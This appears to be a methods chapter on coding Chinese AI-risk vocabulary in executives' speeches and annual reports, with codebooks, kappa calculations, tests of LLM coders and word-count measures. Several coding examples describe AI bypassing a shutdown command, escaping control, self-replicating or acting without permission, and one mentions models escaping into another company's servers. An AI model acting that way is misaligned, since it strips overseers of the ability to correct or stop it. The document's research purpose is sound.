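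## Coding "loss of control", "bottom line" and related terms

In early March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed Chinese news outlet, ran a poll in which 63 per cent of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. *The State of AI Safety in China* cautions that the sample was unrepresentative, with over two-thirds of respondents under 35, and that the meaning of "loss of control" was unclear. People worried about fake videos and people worried about machines taking over could have given the same answer. A count of 失控 ("loss of control") in executives' speeches would be just as ambiguous unless someone read each use and decided what the speaker meant.

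The codebook below sets out the rules for those decisions. Coders apply it to one passage at a time, which is a paragraph of a speech or filing, or one answer in an interview. They may read adjacent paragraphs for context. They record the sense of each key term, then the frame, meaning how the speaker presents the risk. They should read every passage about AI, including those with no key term, because a speaker can describe the danger in other words. For example, Qing Yuan warned of a threat to human survival without using 失控.

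Some examples in the tables come from named sources, mainly Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the official bilingual text of his July speech in Shanghai. Examples without a named source are invented.

### The senses of five terms

**失控 (loss of control).** *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's international security centre (CISS), found no AI-specific definition of 失控 in Chinese-language literature. It divides the word's general meaning into two cases. In the first, a thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A factory robot that stops following its rules fits only the first case if people nearby can still cut the power. An AI that copies itself to servers its owner can't reach fits both. The codebook uses this difference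 to separate industrial failures from AI escaping human control.

| Code for 失控 | Definition | Include if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | People can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system | The AI gets round its limits, or its operators try to stop it and fail | 模型绕过关机指令，最终失控 ("the model bypasses the shutdown command and finally escapes control") |
| State or social | Authorities lose their hold on information, public order or the spread of a technology | Society, opinion or a market gets out of hand | 谣言扩散，舆论失控 ("rumours spread and public opinion gets out of control") |
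| Industrial | A machine or process malfunctions within its task | Operators can still switch it off or repair it | 机械臂失控，产线停工 ("a robot arm went haywire and the line stopped") |
| Ordinary | Costs, budgets or tempers exceed their limits | "Excessive" would keep the meaning | 推理成本失控 ("the cost of running the models is out of control") |
| AI, unspecified | The speaker means AI, but the kind of failure is open | At least two of the senses above fit | 防范失控 ("forestall loss of control"; Xi) |

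Remarks about AI agents fall near the boundary between the human and industrial codes. A remark gets the industrial code if it describes an agent that deletes the wrong files but stops when its operator tells it to, and the human code if it describes an agent that works around a restriction. By that rule, a remark about the OpenAI models' escape into Hugging Face's servers counts as human loss of control.

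Xi's own phrase is harder to code because he called for better measures to forestall loss of control without naming who might lose control of what. Sheehan warns that the phrase doesn't always refer to human control, and Chinese speakers have used it for AI-powered industrial systems going wrong. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Arcesati thought it probably meant AI systems misbehaving. Earlier in the speech Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which supports reading the phrase as loss of human control, but that sentence is many paragraphs away, so "AI, unspecified" is the safer code. An executive who repeats the bare phrase gets the same code, so an analyst can record that the words match without deciding what either speaker meant.

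**底线** (bottom line) means a minimum that nobody may breach. Party writers also use the word in 底线思维, "bottom-line thinking", the habit of preparing for the worst case. Sheehan calls bottom-line thinking a core theme in Chinese discussions of national security. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu (翁春露), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, applies it to AI and identifies an AI "Chernobyl accident" as the event that institutions should guard against.

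| Code for 底线 | Definition | Include if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety minimum | A level of safety that developers or governments must maintain | 安全 or a physical danger accompanies 底线 | 筑牢安全底线 ("build the safety bottom line firmly"; Xi) |
| Bottom-line thinking | Preparing for the worst case | The speaker uses 底线思维 or describes a worst case | 从底线思维出发 ("starting from bottom-line thinking"; Weng) |
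| Legal or ethical minimum | Conduct that law or morality requires | The speaker names law, ethics, privacy or compliance | 守住法律和伦理底线 ("hold the legal and ethical bottom line") |
| Profit | The lowest margin or price that a company will accept | The speaker names money or terms of business | 毛利率底线是两成 ("our floor for gross margin is 20 per cent") |

A passage can have two of these codes, as when a speaker mentions a "safety and ethical bottom line". The profit code matters most for English transcripts, because "the bottom line" on an English earnings call often means net profit, for which Chinese has a separate word, 净利润.

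According to Sheehan, Chinese officials in the 2010s used 可控 ("controllable") to mean a vague idea of sovereign or state control over the technologies that make up AI. Explicit references to human control over AI appeared from the early 2020s, and people now also use the term to mean industrial control. Arcesati adds cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology to these meanings. An executive who said 可控 in both 2018 and 2026 may have meant Chinese-made chips the first time and human control over AI models the second. A word count would miss that change in meaning.

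The word also appears in a stock series of adjectives. *人工智能风险治理报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology [CAICT], 2024) quotes one version from Xi's 2023 initiative: 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 ("safety, reliability, controllability, fairness").

| Code for 可控 | Definition | Include if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | People can direct, correct or stop AI | The speaker refers to AI's behaviour or goals | 模型行为可控、可纠正 ("the model's behaviour is controllable and correctable") |
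| State or domestic | China or Chinese firms hold the technology | The speaker names supply, ownership or 自主 ("independent") | 芯片要自主可控 ("chips must be independent and controllable") |
| Technical | A machine, network or process stays within set limits | The speaker names equipment or a measurable limit | 生产全程可控 ("the whole production process is controllable") |
| Ordinary | Costs or schedules remain manageable | The speaker refers to routine business | 成本可控 ("costs are under control") |
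| Stock phrase | 可控 in an official series, with no clue to its sense | Nothing nearby settles the meaning | 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable, controllable"; Xi) |

Coders shouldn't use the year to decide whether 可控 ("controllable") refers to state control or human control. If they assigned every use from 2018 to state control and every use from 2026 to human control, the results would reproduce Sheehan's history whether or not executives had followed it.

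**红线 (red line).** Strictly, a 红线 is a limit that nobody may cross and a 底线 (bottom line) is a minimum standard, but speakers often use them interchangeably. The scientists' statement of March 2024 used "red lines" for things that AI must never do, such as replicate itself without human approval. A company's lawyers may use the same term for rules on customer data.

| Code for 红线 | Definition | Include if | Example |
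|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaviour | Something AI must never do | The speaker names an action or ability of AI | 自我复制是红线 ("self-replication is a red line") |
| Legal or ethical | Conduct that law or morality forbids | The speaker names law, privacy or compliance | 泄露用户数据是红线 ("leaking user data is a red line") |
| Political | Speech or conduct that the state forbids | The speaker names ideology, sovereignty or banned content | 分裂国家是红线 ("splitting the country is a red line") |
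| Business | A limit that a company sets itself | The speaker names quality, cash or staff conduct | 产品质量是红线 ("product quality is a red line") |
| AI, unspecified | A limit on AI that the speaker doesn't describe | AI is the subject and no other code fits | AI发展要有红线 ("AI development needs red lines") |

**安全 (safety or security).** Specialists disagree about how far Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety overlap. Alex Colville of the China Media Project notes that Sheehan sees 人工智能安全 ("AI safety/security") starting to include international concerns about existential risk. Colville points instead to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. These require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a pledge on 人工智能安全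 three months earlier contributed to the standards.

The two readings are compatible because the term covers both subjects. An executive who promises 人工智能安全 without elaborating may mean runaway models, political filters or both, so the passage should get the unspecified code. Some speakers are more precise. For example, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2026) contrasts 人工智能安全 with "traditional" cybersecurity and data security.

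| Code for 安全 | Definition | Include if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI | Preventing AI from hurting people or escaping control | The speaker names an accident or dangerous behaviour by AI | 智能体擅自行动，安全难保 ("when agents act without permission, safety is hard to guarantee") |
| Cyber or data | Protecting systems, models or data from attack or leaks | The speaker names an attacker, a leak, 网络安全 or 数据安全 | 网络安全、数据安全 ("cybersecurity, data security"; CAICT) |
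| Political or content | Keeping forbidden material out of AI output | The speaker names content, ideology or social stability | 生成内容要安全合规 ("generated content must be safe and compliant") |
| National | Protecting the state against rivals | The speaker uses 国家安全 or names a foreign threat | 泛化国家安全概念 ("overstretching the concept of national security"; Xi) |
| Unspecified | A general commitment | Nothing nearby settles the meaning | 发展和安全并重 ("equal weight to development and safety/security"; Xi) |

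### What English counts miss

Xi's July speech contains 安全 nine times. The official English version has "security" six times and "safety" once, in a phrase that uses both words for a single 安全. It also translates 可靠, which means "reliable", as "secure" in the phrase "safe, secure and controllable". Someone who counted only the English words would think that Xi had talked mostly about attackers and rival states. The newsletter Sinocism edited another translation, Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It translates the question 安全如何保障 as "how is safety to be guaranteed?", where the official version has "security".

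The official translation and the English news account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs both translate 安全底线 (literally "security bottom line") as "line of security". A researcher working in English would therefore conclude that this speech could not have prompted an executive to talk about a bottom line.

An omission in translation can also lead a coder to date a signal to the wrong year. Sheehan notes that the Chinese text of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, includes the term "secondary risks" but the official English translation leaves it out. Anyone searching only the official English texts of the framework and Xi's speech would date the phrase to the speech, ten months later, and would wrongly conclude that an executive who used it in early 2026 did so before the leadership.

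Coders should work from the Chinese text, with any translation beside it as an aid. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) warn in *China x AI Reference list* that automatic translation can't convey the significance of a particular word, especially in official statements.

### How the speaker presents the risk

Two executives can use 失控 ("loss of control") in the same sense and make opposite points. One might say 有人担心AI失控，我认为言过其实 ("some people worry about AI escaping control; I think they exaggerate"). A word count would treat this hypothetical remark as a warning, so coders answer five more questions about each passage that mentions a risk.

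| Field | Question | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What goes wrong? | AI escapes control; people misuse AI; malfunction; job losses; foreign threat; harmful content; other |
| Severity | How bad could it get? | Catastrophic; society-wide; limited; not stated |
| Responsible actor | Who causes the danger, and who should deal with it? (two entries) | The speaker's company; the industry; users or criminals; China's government; other governments; AI itself (as cause only); nobody named |
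| Remedy | What should they do? | Halt or limit development; test and monitor; make rules; do safety research; cooperate abroad; build better AI; none |
| Stance | Does the speaker accept the risk as real? | Endorses; reports; dismisses |

A harm is coded as "catastrophic" only if it involves deaths on a massive scale or a lasting loss of humanity's ability to govern itself. A passage counts as a warning of severe risk if the speaker agrees that the risk is real and either the hazard is AI escaping control or the severity is catastrophic. In a borderline case, DeepSeek's Chen Deli said in November 2025 that the end of human work would shake society. His remark doesn't count because its hazard is coded as job losses and its severity as society-wide harm.

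The hazard field should code misuse and loss of control separately. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI as two growing concerns in China's standards roadmap. A company that releases its models openly might take up the concern about loss of control and avoid the one about open-source abuse, and a single code for "AI risk" would hide that choice.

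The actor field distinguishes between official signals that use the same terms. An executive echoing the minister of state security's warning about American models would name a foreign cause, while an executive echoing Xi's Shanghai speech would be more likely to name AI itself or no one.

The code for stance depends on whose view the speaker is giving. In the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, the sentence citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of complete loss of control reports a risk. Robin Li played down the risk in Tianjin when he called stagnation the greatest danger, so that passage is coded "dismisses". If a speaker reports someone else's warning and then agrees with it, the code is "endorses".

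An invented passage shows the fields together: 智能体一旦失控，可能危及人类存亡。我们会先测试再发布，也希望各国制定规则 ("if agents escape control, they could threaten human survival. We will test before release, and we hope countries will make rules"). A coder would record the hazard as AI escaping control, the severity as catastrophic, the cause as AI, and the actors who should respond as the speaker's company and governments. The remedies are testing and rules, and the speaker treats the risk as real.

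### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Two people who read Chinese well should code the same passages without seeing each other's answers. Whoever prepares the passages should remove the date, the speaker and the company, because a coder who knows that a remark came a week after Xi's speech may be more likely to find Xi's meaning in it. Coders will recognise some famous remarks anyway and should note when they do.

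The simplest check is the percentage of passages on which the coders agree, but two people who guessed would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coders A and B decide whether each of 100 passages refers to humans losing control of AI.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
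| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder says yes 30 per cent of the time. If they answered at random at that rate, they would both say yes on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the passages and both say no on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible above chance:

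κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A score of 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement. Content analysts often ask for about 0.8 and accept about 0.67 for tentative conclusions, so these coders shouldn't start on the full corpus yet.

The coders should first work out why they disagreed on the 20 passages. Perhaps 12 contain only the bare phrase 防范失控, 5 concern agents and 3 are slips of attention (these figures are also invented). Rules like those given above for 失控 would settle the first two groups, and the slips need no new rule. The coders then test the new wording on 100 fresh passages, because they would remember discussing the old ones.

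Clearer rules can greatly improve agreement between coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, rewrote the instructions for a task about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders. The coders were reading the same texts for the second time, so familiarity may explain part of the gain.

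*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) describes a more formal procedure for training coders of Chinese policy texts. Coders study a guide and 90 worked examples with written reasons, and take a blind 30-item test before and after. For each pair of texts, they must first decide explicitly whether both concern the same policy. This is meant to stop them from marking a difficult pair "irrelevant" to avoid reading it closely. Coders might use "unspecified" in the codebook above for the same reason. Requiring them to write down the two senses they couldn't choose between should reduce its use.

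Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most passages if what they are looking for is rare, as warnings of severe risk probably are. In another invented set of 100 passages, both coders say yes to 2 and no to 94, and they disagree on the other 4, with each coder saying yes to 2 of them. They agree 96 per cent of the time, but kappa is only about 0.48. Nakamura and colleagues found this pattern in four of the 14 studies they repeated, where coders agreed on more than 85 per cent of texts but alpha stayed below 0.45. Gwet's AC1, which Chang and colleagues report beside kappa, is less sensitive to rarity and would be about 0.96 here. Because the two figures can differ so much, researchers should publish the full table of yes and no answers with them.

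Careful readers will disagree about some passages under any coding rules. A third reader can settle these for the main analysis, but the researchers should keep the original codes and calculate kappa from them. Nakamura and colleagues also propose reporting a range, counting every ambiguous text first as no and then as yes. If all 20 disputed passages in the first example were ambiguous, the share about human loss of control would lie between 20 and 40 per cent. If the ranges for two periods overlap, the difference between them is too uncertain to support a claim that executives' language tracked official policy.

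### Language models as coders

Large language models can code thousands of passages in the time a person needs for a few dozen, and researchers already use them on Chinese political text. In *CAPC-CG*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026) used models under expert direction to label central government directives from 1949 onwards by how clear or ambiguous their signals are. Model performance seems to depend heavily on the task.

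Chang and colleagues tested language models on the difficult task of deciding whether the later of two Chinese policy directives continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy, or concerned something else. Across 1,000 pairs, the best model without special training agreed with the expert labels at a kappa of 0.34. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.26 and 0.28. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.53 on a smaller set, and a small open model that the team trained on expert labels reached 0.52.

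Those figures probably exaggerate the gap between models and people. The two experts' 0.53 measures how well they agreed with each other, but the team scored the models against labels made under an earlier, looser rule about which directives were related. When the experts applied the final, stricter rule, each agreed with the earlier labels on only about 44 per cent of those judgements. The four commercial models are also more than a year old.

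Nakamura and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5 from April 2026, on the simpler question of whether a single text fits a category, which is closer to deciding the sense of 失控. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, human alpha averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the humans. On the other seven, human alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The human coders were the study's three authors, who did no training or pilot coding, so a well-trained pair should reach a higher alpha.

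One task resembled frame coding because coders had to recognise when climate change was presented as a security matter. The human coders agreed on 87 per cent of comparisons, but alpha was only 0.43. If people find frames this hard to code, a model's agreement with any one coder is weak evidence that the model is right.

Even fairly accurate coding can lead to a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong statistical conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. For ideology and frame coding, the figure passed 65 per cent with some set-ups. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but even highly accurate models in the study led to some wrong conclusions, and the risk was greatest for results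 close to the threshold of statistical significance. By choosing among models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive in 94 per cent of the cases where there was no real effect.

A study of executives should therefore fix the model, its version and the exact prompt in writing before it codes any statement. The prompt should contain the codebook and nothing about the expected result. When one of Chang and colleagues' prompts stated that about 90 per cent of pairs shared a topic, the four commercial models labelled at least 95 per cent of the pairs as related, although the true figure was about 73 per cent.

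*The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-written scenarios about policy risks, offers a good way to check a model's coding. Two raters refined the codebook over three rounds, froze it, and then coded 200 new responses without seeing the model's labels. Half the responses were drawn at random, and the other half were chosen to include enough positive cases. On the random half, kappa was 0.80 between the two raters, and 0.71 and 0.66 between the model and each rater. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.71 figure ran from 0.39 to 0.93, so 100 responses are too few to show that a model is nearly as good as a person.

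Checking only the passages a model labels does not show how many relevant passages it missed. In *Wording Matters* (2026), a study of 694 policy documents on generative AI, a researcher reviewed 342 labels assigned by AI agents and confirmed 331. According to the study, this review measured whether the labels were correct but not whether the agents found every relevant passage, because reading enough whole documents would have cost too much. A corpus of a few hundred speeches is small enough for people to read a random sample in full and look for missed passages.

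Researchers should sample passages separately from before and after each official signal, because a model that misses more warnings in one period can create a false trend. In a hypothetical example, executives warn of severe risk in 10 per cent of passages both before and after Xi's speech in July 2026. Before the speech, they describe the danger in varied ways, and the model catches 60 per cent of the warnings. Afterwards, more of them use the standard phrase, and the model catches 90 per cent. The measured share rises from 6 to 9 per cent, although executives warn just as often as before.

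Statistical corrections that combine a human-coded sample with the model's labels can remove much of this kind of error. But in tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections that reduced false positives to the intended level also raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Because the corpus covers so few executives, it is better to use the model to screen the passages. People can then code every passage it marks as a possible warning and a random sample of those it rejects from each period.

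## Counting words and frames in speeches and annual reports

Researchers use a codebook to decide what a single passage means. To compare a 5,000-character speech with a 300,000-character annual report, or 2023 with 2026, they also need figures that don't rise just because the texts are longer, more numerous or more repetitive. They clean the text, divide the Chinese into words, match the terms, set repeated passages aside and then calculate rates. The order matters because a mistake in an early step affects every later figure.

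### Preparing the text

Annual reports usually come as PDF files, and software can't always extract the text. Management researchers measuring nationalist language in Chinese listed companies' reports from 2000 to 2020 started with 45,713 files. They lost 2,279 because the extraction failed, and another 2,149 because they couldn't find the section they wanted or it had fewer than 100 usable words. Losing almost one file in ten is tolerable in a corpus of that size, but in a study of ten firms, each unreadable report means losing a company's data for that year, so someone should open each failed file and repair it by hand.

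Cleaning removes page headers and tables of figures, which would otherwise inflate the character count. It also rejoins words that the page layout has split. If 失 ends one line and 控 begins the next, a search for 失控 ("loss of control") will miss the word unless the program first deletes the line break. Companies listed in Hong Kong generally publish their Chinese reports in traditional characters. 失控, 可控 ("controllable") and 安全 ("safety" or "security") look the same in both scripts, but 底线 ("bottom line") becomes 底線 and 红线 ("red line") becomes 紅線. A search in simplified characters would find the first three terms but miss the last two. Converting all the texts to simplified characters first avoids this.

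Chinese has no spaces between words, so a plain search can match characters that belong to two different words. China Media Project (2022) gives an example from a Party congress report, where a search for 民主 ("democracy") also matches 人民主体, a phrase about the people's main role. Searches for the AI terms can produce similar false matches. 损失控制 ("limiting financial losses") contains 失控, 彻底线上化 ("moving entirely online") contains 底线, and 许可控制 ("permission control") contains 可控.

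Segmentation programs cut sentences into words before the search, which prevents most of these false matches. The nationalism researchers used Jieba, a common one. These programs also make mistakes, such as cutting 底线思维 ("bottom-line thinking") in two, so researchers should add set phrases to the program's dictionary. They can then run the search with and without segmentation and read only the passages where the results differ.

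The counting program should match the longest phrases first. China Media Project notes that 安全 ("safety" or "security") in the 2022 congress report covers national security, workplace safety and supply chains, and recommends counting full phrases. If the program first counts 国家安全 ("national security") and 安全生产 ("workplace safety") as separate terms, the coders have fewer remaining uses of 安全 to interpret.

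The last step before counting is to find repeated text. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) studied the annual reports of British listed companies. Its 2025 corpus had 1,561 documents from only 884 companies, because some had filed the same report in two formats or on a second exchange. Companies also reuse paragraphs from the previous year's report. A program can split each paragraph into overlapping strings of, say, eight characters and label the paragraph "carried over" if last year's report contains at least 90 per cent of them. Labelling these paragraphs is better than deleting them, since a company that keeps a warning has still chosen to publish it. The researcher can then report all mentions and new mentions separately.

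### Rates and shares

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's annual report grows from 200,000 to 300,000 characters and its mentions of AI loss of control rise from 4 to 6. The count has risen by half. The rate is the number of mentions divided by the number of characters, times 100,000:

4 / 200,000 × 100,000 = 2

6 / 300,000 × 100,000 = 2

The company wrote more overall, and loss of control remained the same small share of the report. Even if the rate had changed, counts this low would be weak evidence of a real shift. If mentions occurred independently, a count of 4 would be compatible with an underlying average from about 1 to 10, and a count of 6 with one from about 2 to 13.

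A rate doesn't show how widely a frame has spread, so researchers should also report the share of documents that contain it. For example, if 20 executives each give a 5,000-character speech and the speeches mention loss of control 20 times in total, the rate is 20 per 100,000 characters whether one executive used the term 20 times or ten used it twice. The share of speeches is 5 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, and only the second looks like a change among executives in general. The share also depends on document length, because a longer document has more room for at least one mention.

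Speeches and annual reports need separate rates, because a single mention in a 5,000-character speech amounts to 20 per 100,000 characters, which few annual reports would approach. Chinese and English texts also need separate rates, because Alibaba and Baidu write their American filings in English, and a rate per 100,000 words isn't comparable with one per 100,000 characters.

Researchers should also calculate risk language as a share of the material about AI, as they would for executives' statements. In Jaworski and Sutton's corpus, the number of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025, while the number that mentioned AI at all rose from 199 to 1,023. The share of reports mentioning AI that called it a risk therefore rose from 14 per cent to 63 per cent. Risk language increased much more than the growth in AI language alone would explain.

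### Counts of AI risk in British and American reports

The closest precedents for counting AI risk in company reports come from outside China. Jaworski and Sutton processed 9,821 reports published from 2020 to early 2026. A program first extracted passages containing an AI term, such as "machine learning" or the name of an AI product, with two paragraphs of context on either side. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then marked whether each of the 24,189 passages described AI use, a risk, a supplier or an actual harm. A second stage sorted the risks into ten categories and rated how specific each statement was.

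The share of all reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports contained risk disclosure that the classifier rated as substantive, meaning that it described a specific mechanism and concrete controls or targets. The lowest rating on the scale is boilerplate, text so general that any company could print it unchanged, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".

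In a test on 474 passages that a person had coded, the classifier found 97 per cent of the risk passages, and 82 per cent of those it marked as risk were correct. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the only coder settled disagreements after seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier did worse at distinguishing the ten risk categories, where the average overlap between its labels and the coder's was 0.33, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

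None of the ten categories covers loss of human control over AI. In a side test, the model could write its own labels for 96 risk mentions, and every theme it produced fitted the existing list. This suggests that British annual reports rarely warn about loss of control, though a broad category such as "operational" could have included a few such warnings. They may be just as rare in Chinese annual reports. A study of Chinese executives would keep the AI filter, add loss of control as a category and have people code the passages.

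Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, used a simpler method. They searched more than 30,000 American annual filings, known as 10-Ks, for a list of AI terms and recorded which section each match came from. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. Among companies that mentioned AI at all, the number of distinct AI sentences per filing rose from about 5 to 9. Only two of 385 randomly checked matches had nothing to do with AI, but the check couldn't count relevant passages that used other words.

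### Word lists built from embeddings

A fixed list of terms misses passages that express the same idea in other words. To find more terms, the nationalism researchers trained a model called word2vec on the management discussion sections of 41,285 Chinese annual reports, where managers have the most freedom over wording. Word2vec represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, called a word embedding. Words with similar neighbours get similar numbers.

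They wanted to measure national pride, national revival, the company's role in that revival, and anti-foreign feeling. For each theme they took 10 to 15 starting words from the top 100 results of a Baidu search, and kept those that more than two-thirds of a panel of six people judged relevant. They averaged the vectors of the starting words, looked for the words closest to that average, removed irrelevant ones by hand and kept 100. A report's score was the weighted count of all 400 words relative to its length:

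score = 100 × sum of (count of each word × its weight) / total number of words

weight = ln(1 + number of reports / number of reports containing the word)

Rarer words get a higher weight. In an invented corpus of 1,000 reports, a word that appears in 100 of them gets a weight of about 2.4, and a word that appears in 900 gets about 0.75.

The average score nearly doubled, from 0.368 in 2000 to 0.725 in 2020. To test the measure, the researchers checked whether it ranked companies in the expected order. State-owned firms scored higher than private ones, and firms founded before 1992, when China formally abandoned the planned economy, scored higher than later ones. A comparison with an anonymous survey of private business owners was less convincing, because the researchers could only match averages by city and the correlations of 0.16 to 0.25 were not statistically significant.

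The most relevant result for AI is that scores were higher at companies with more individual investors and lower at those with more foreign sales, but companies with larger government subsidies didn't score higher overall. The researchers concluded that firms may have aimed this language more at customers and shareholders than at officials. About a third of the subsidy figures were missing, so the evidence against a government motive is weak. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that Chinese companies use official-sounding language only to please officials.

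The method would need changes to measure AI risk. Statements by executives at ten firms are too small a corpus to train an embedding, so the model would have to learn from a larger body of Chinese writing about technology. Researchers would also need to check the words it suggests carefully, because opposites often appear in similar contexts. 失控 ("out of control") and 可控 ("controllable") could easily end up close together, and a standard embedding gives 失控 the same vector whether the speaker means an AI model or a budget. The weights should stay fixed for the whole period, as they did in the nationalism study. If researchers recalculated them every year, a phrase would lose weight as more executives took it up, and the score would understate the change they wanted to detect.

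### Similarity to an official text

Other methods compare whole texts. The most common measure, cosine similarity, treats each text as a list of word counts and compares the proportions of those counts. It multiplies the two texts' counts for each word, adds the results, and divides the total by the two lists' lengths multiplied together, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if the proportions are identical. The invented example below uses only three terms.

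| Text | High-quality development | Innovation | Loss of control | Similarity to official text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Speech A | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Speech B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.93 |

For speech A, the products add up to (2 × 0) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 10. The official text's length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 and the speech's length is √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 10 / 15, or 0.67. For speech B, the products add up to 14, so the similarity is 14 / 15, or 0.93. Speech B scores much higher because it shares the official text's stock phrases, even though it never mentions loss of control and speech A warns about it.

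This is a serious problem with Chinese political language. Party leaders use fixed formulations called tifa (提法) to announce collective assessments and new policies, according to the American research organisation RAND. Companies borrow them too. The listed firm that runs the online edition of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, tells investors that it adheres to Xi Jinping Thought, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Many Faces of the People's Daily*. The firm's annual report would probably score as similar to almost any official text.

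Removing stock phrases is only a partial fix. If the researcher deletes "high-quality development" from the example, both speeches score 0.89, because "innovation" still raises speech B's similarity to the official text. A better check is to compare each speech with a second official text from the same month on another subject. If the similarity of executives' speeches to Xi's July 2026 speech on AI rose no more than their similarity to, say, a speech on agriculture, the executives had probably just adopted more official language in general.

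Kong and Shi (2024), in *Policy perception of Chinese private firms and corporate investment efficiency*, applied a textual similarity index to the forward-looking statements in private listed companies' annual reports. They treated the score as a measure of how well a company perceives policy. Firms with higher scores tended to invest more efficiently afterwards, especially if they were short of finance. Larger government subsidies probably weakened the link. The results held in further checks, which suggests that the score reflects a real difference between companies. That difference may be good management rather than attention to policy, since a well-run company could both write careful forecasts and invest well. For AI risk, a researcher would compare only the passages about AI with the risk passages of one named policy signal, and would still have to read the highest-scoring pairs.

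### Overlap with regulations

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares policies by the categories of risk they cover rather than by stock phrases. The team read eight government policies and 16 company policies line by line and grouped the risks into 314 specific types under 45 broader headings. They did this by hand because language models might invent entries. They then compared the terms of use of DeepSeek and Baidu with China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which covered 20 of the 45 headings. Each company's policies covered more than 90 per cent of the categories in the measures.

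The figure has no baseline, so it is not strong evidence that the companies followed the government. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70 per cent of all 45 headings, so a foreign company could overlap heavily with the Chinese rules without having read them. The team also left out companies whose policies were too general to add categories, including Alibaba and 01.AI, which probably raised the measured overlap.

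The headings that other companies omitted are better evidence. Of the nine developers in the study, only DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited uses that disrupt social order, a category found in China's regulations but not in the American or European ones. Since Chinese law requires both companies to reduce many of the listed risks, this is good evidence of compliance, but it is little help in judging whether executives choose to repeat what leaders say in speeches.

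The two categories missing from both companies' policies were advice in heavily regulated industries and "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems". The second is the closest to loss of control, although the Chinese measures refer to more mundane uses, such as automated control systems and critical infrastructure. Both companies instead had disclaimers that made users bear the risks of using the service. A researcher who reported only the 90 per cent figure would miss that the overlap excluded the category closest to the claim under test.

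To adapt the method, coders would list the risks named in each official signal and mark which of them appear in Chinese and foreign executives' statements before and after it. AIR 2024 didn't compare earlier and later versions of DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies, so it can't show whether the two companies' language changed.

### Measuring the official side

Researchers also need to measure how much official texts emphasized a risk at different times, and they usually use the *People's Daily*. Lingua Sinica, a publication linked to the China Media Project, explains that the newspaper suits frequency counts because its length and density are stable and its language is formal and repetitive. Repetition is a sign of importance. For example, when Xi meets several foreign leaders at one summit, the newspaper runs a separate article for each meeting.

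For the same reason, counts follow the political calendar. Xi appeared in close to 600 headlines in 2025, down 21 per cent, and some observers had already taken lower numbers as a sign that he was losing power. Lingua Sinica suggested that fewer foreign trips might explain the fall, and noted that he still had more than three times as many headlines as Premier Li Qiang. A count of articles on AI safety will likewise tend to jump every July, when WAIC takes place. Comparing each July with the previous one, and counting all reports of a speech as one signal, would remove much of that effect.

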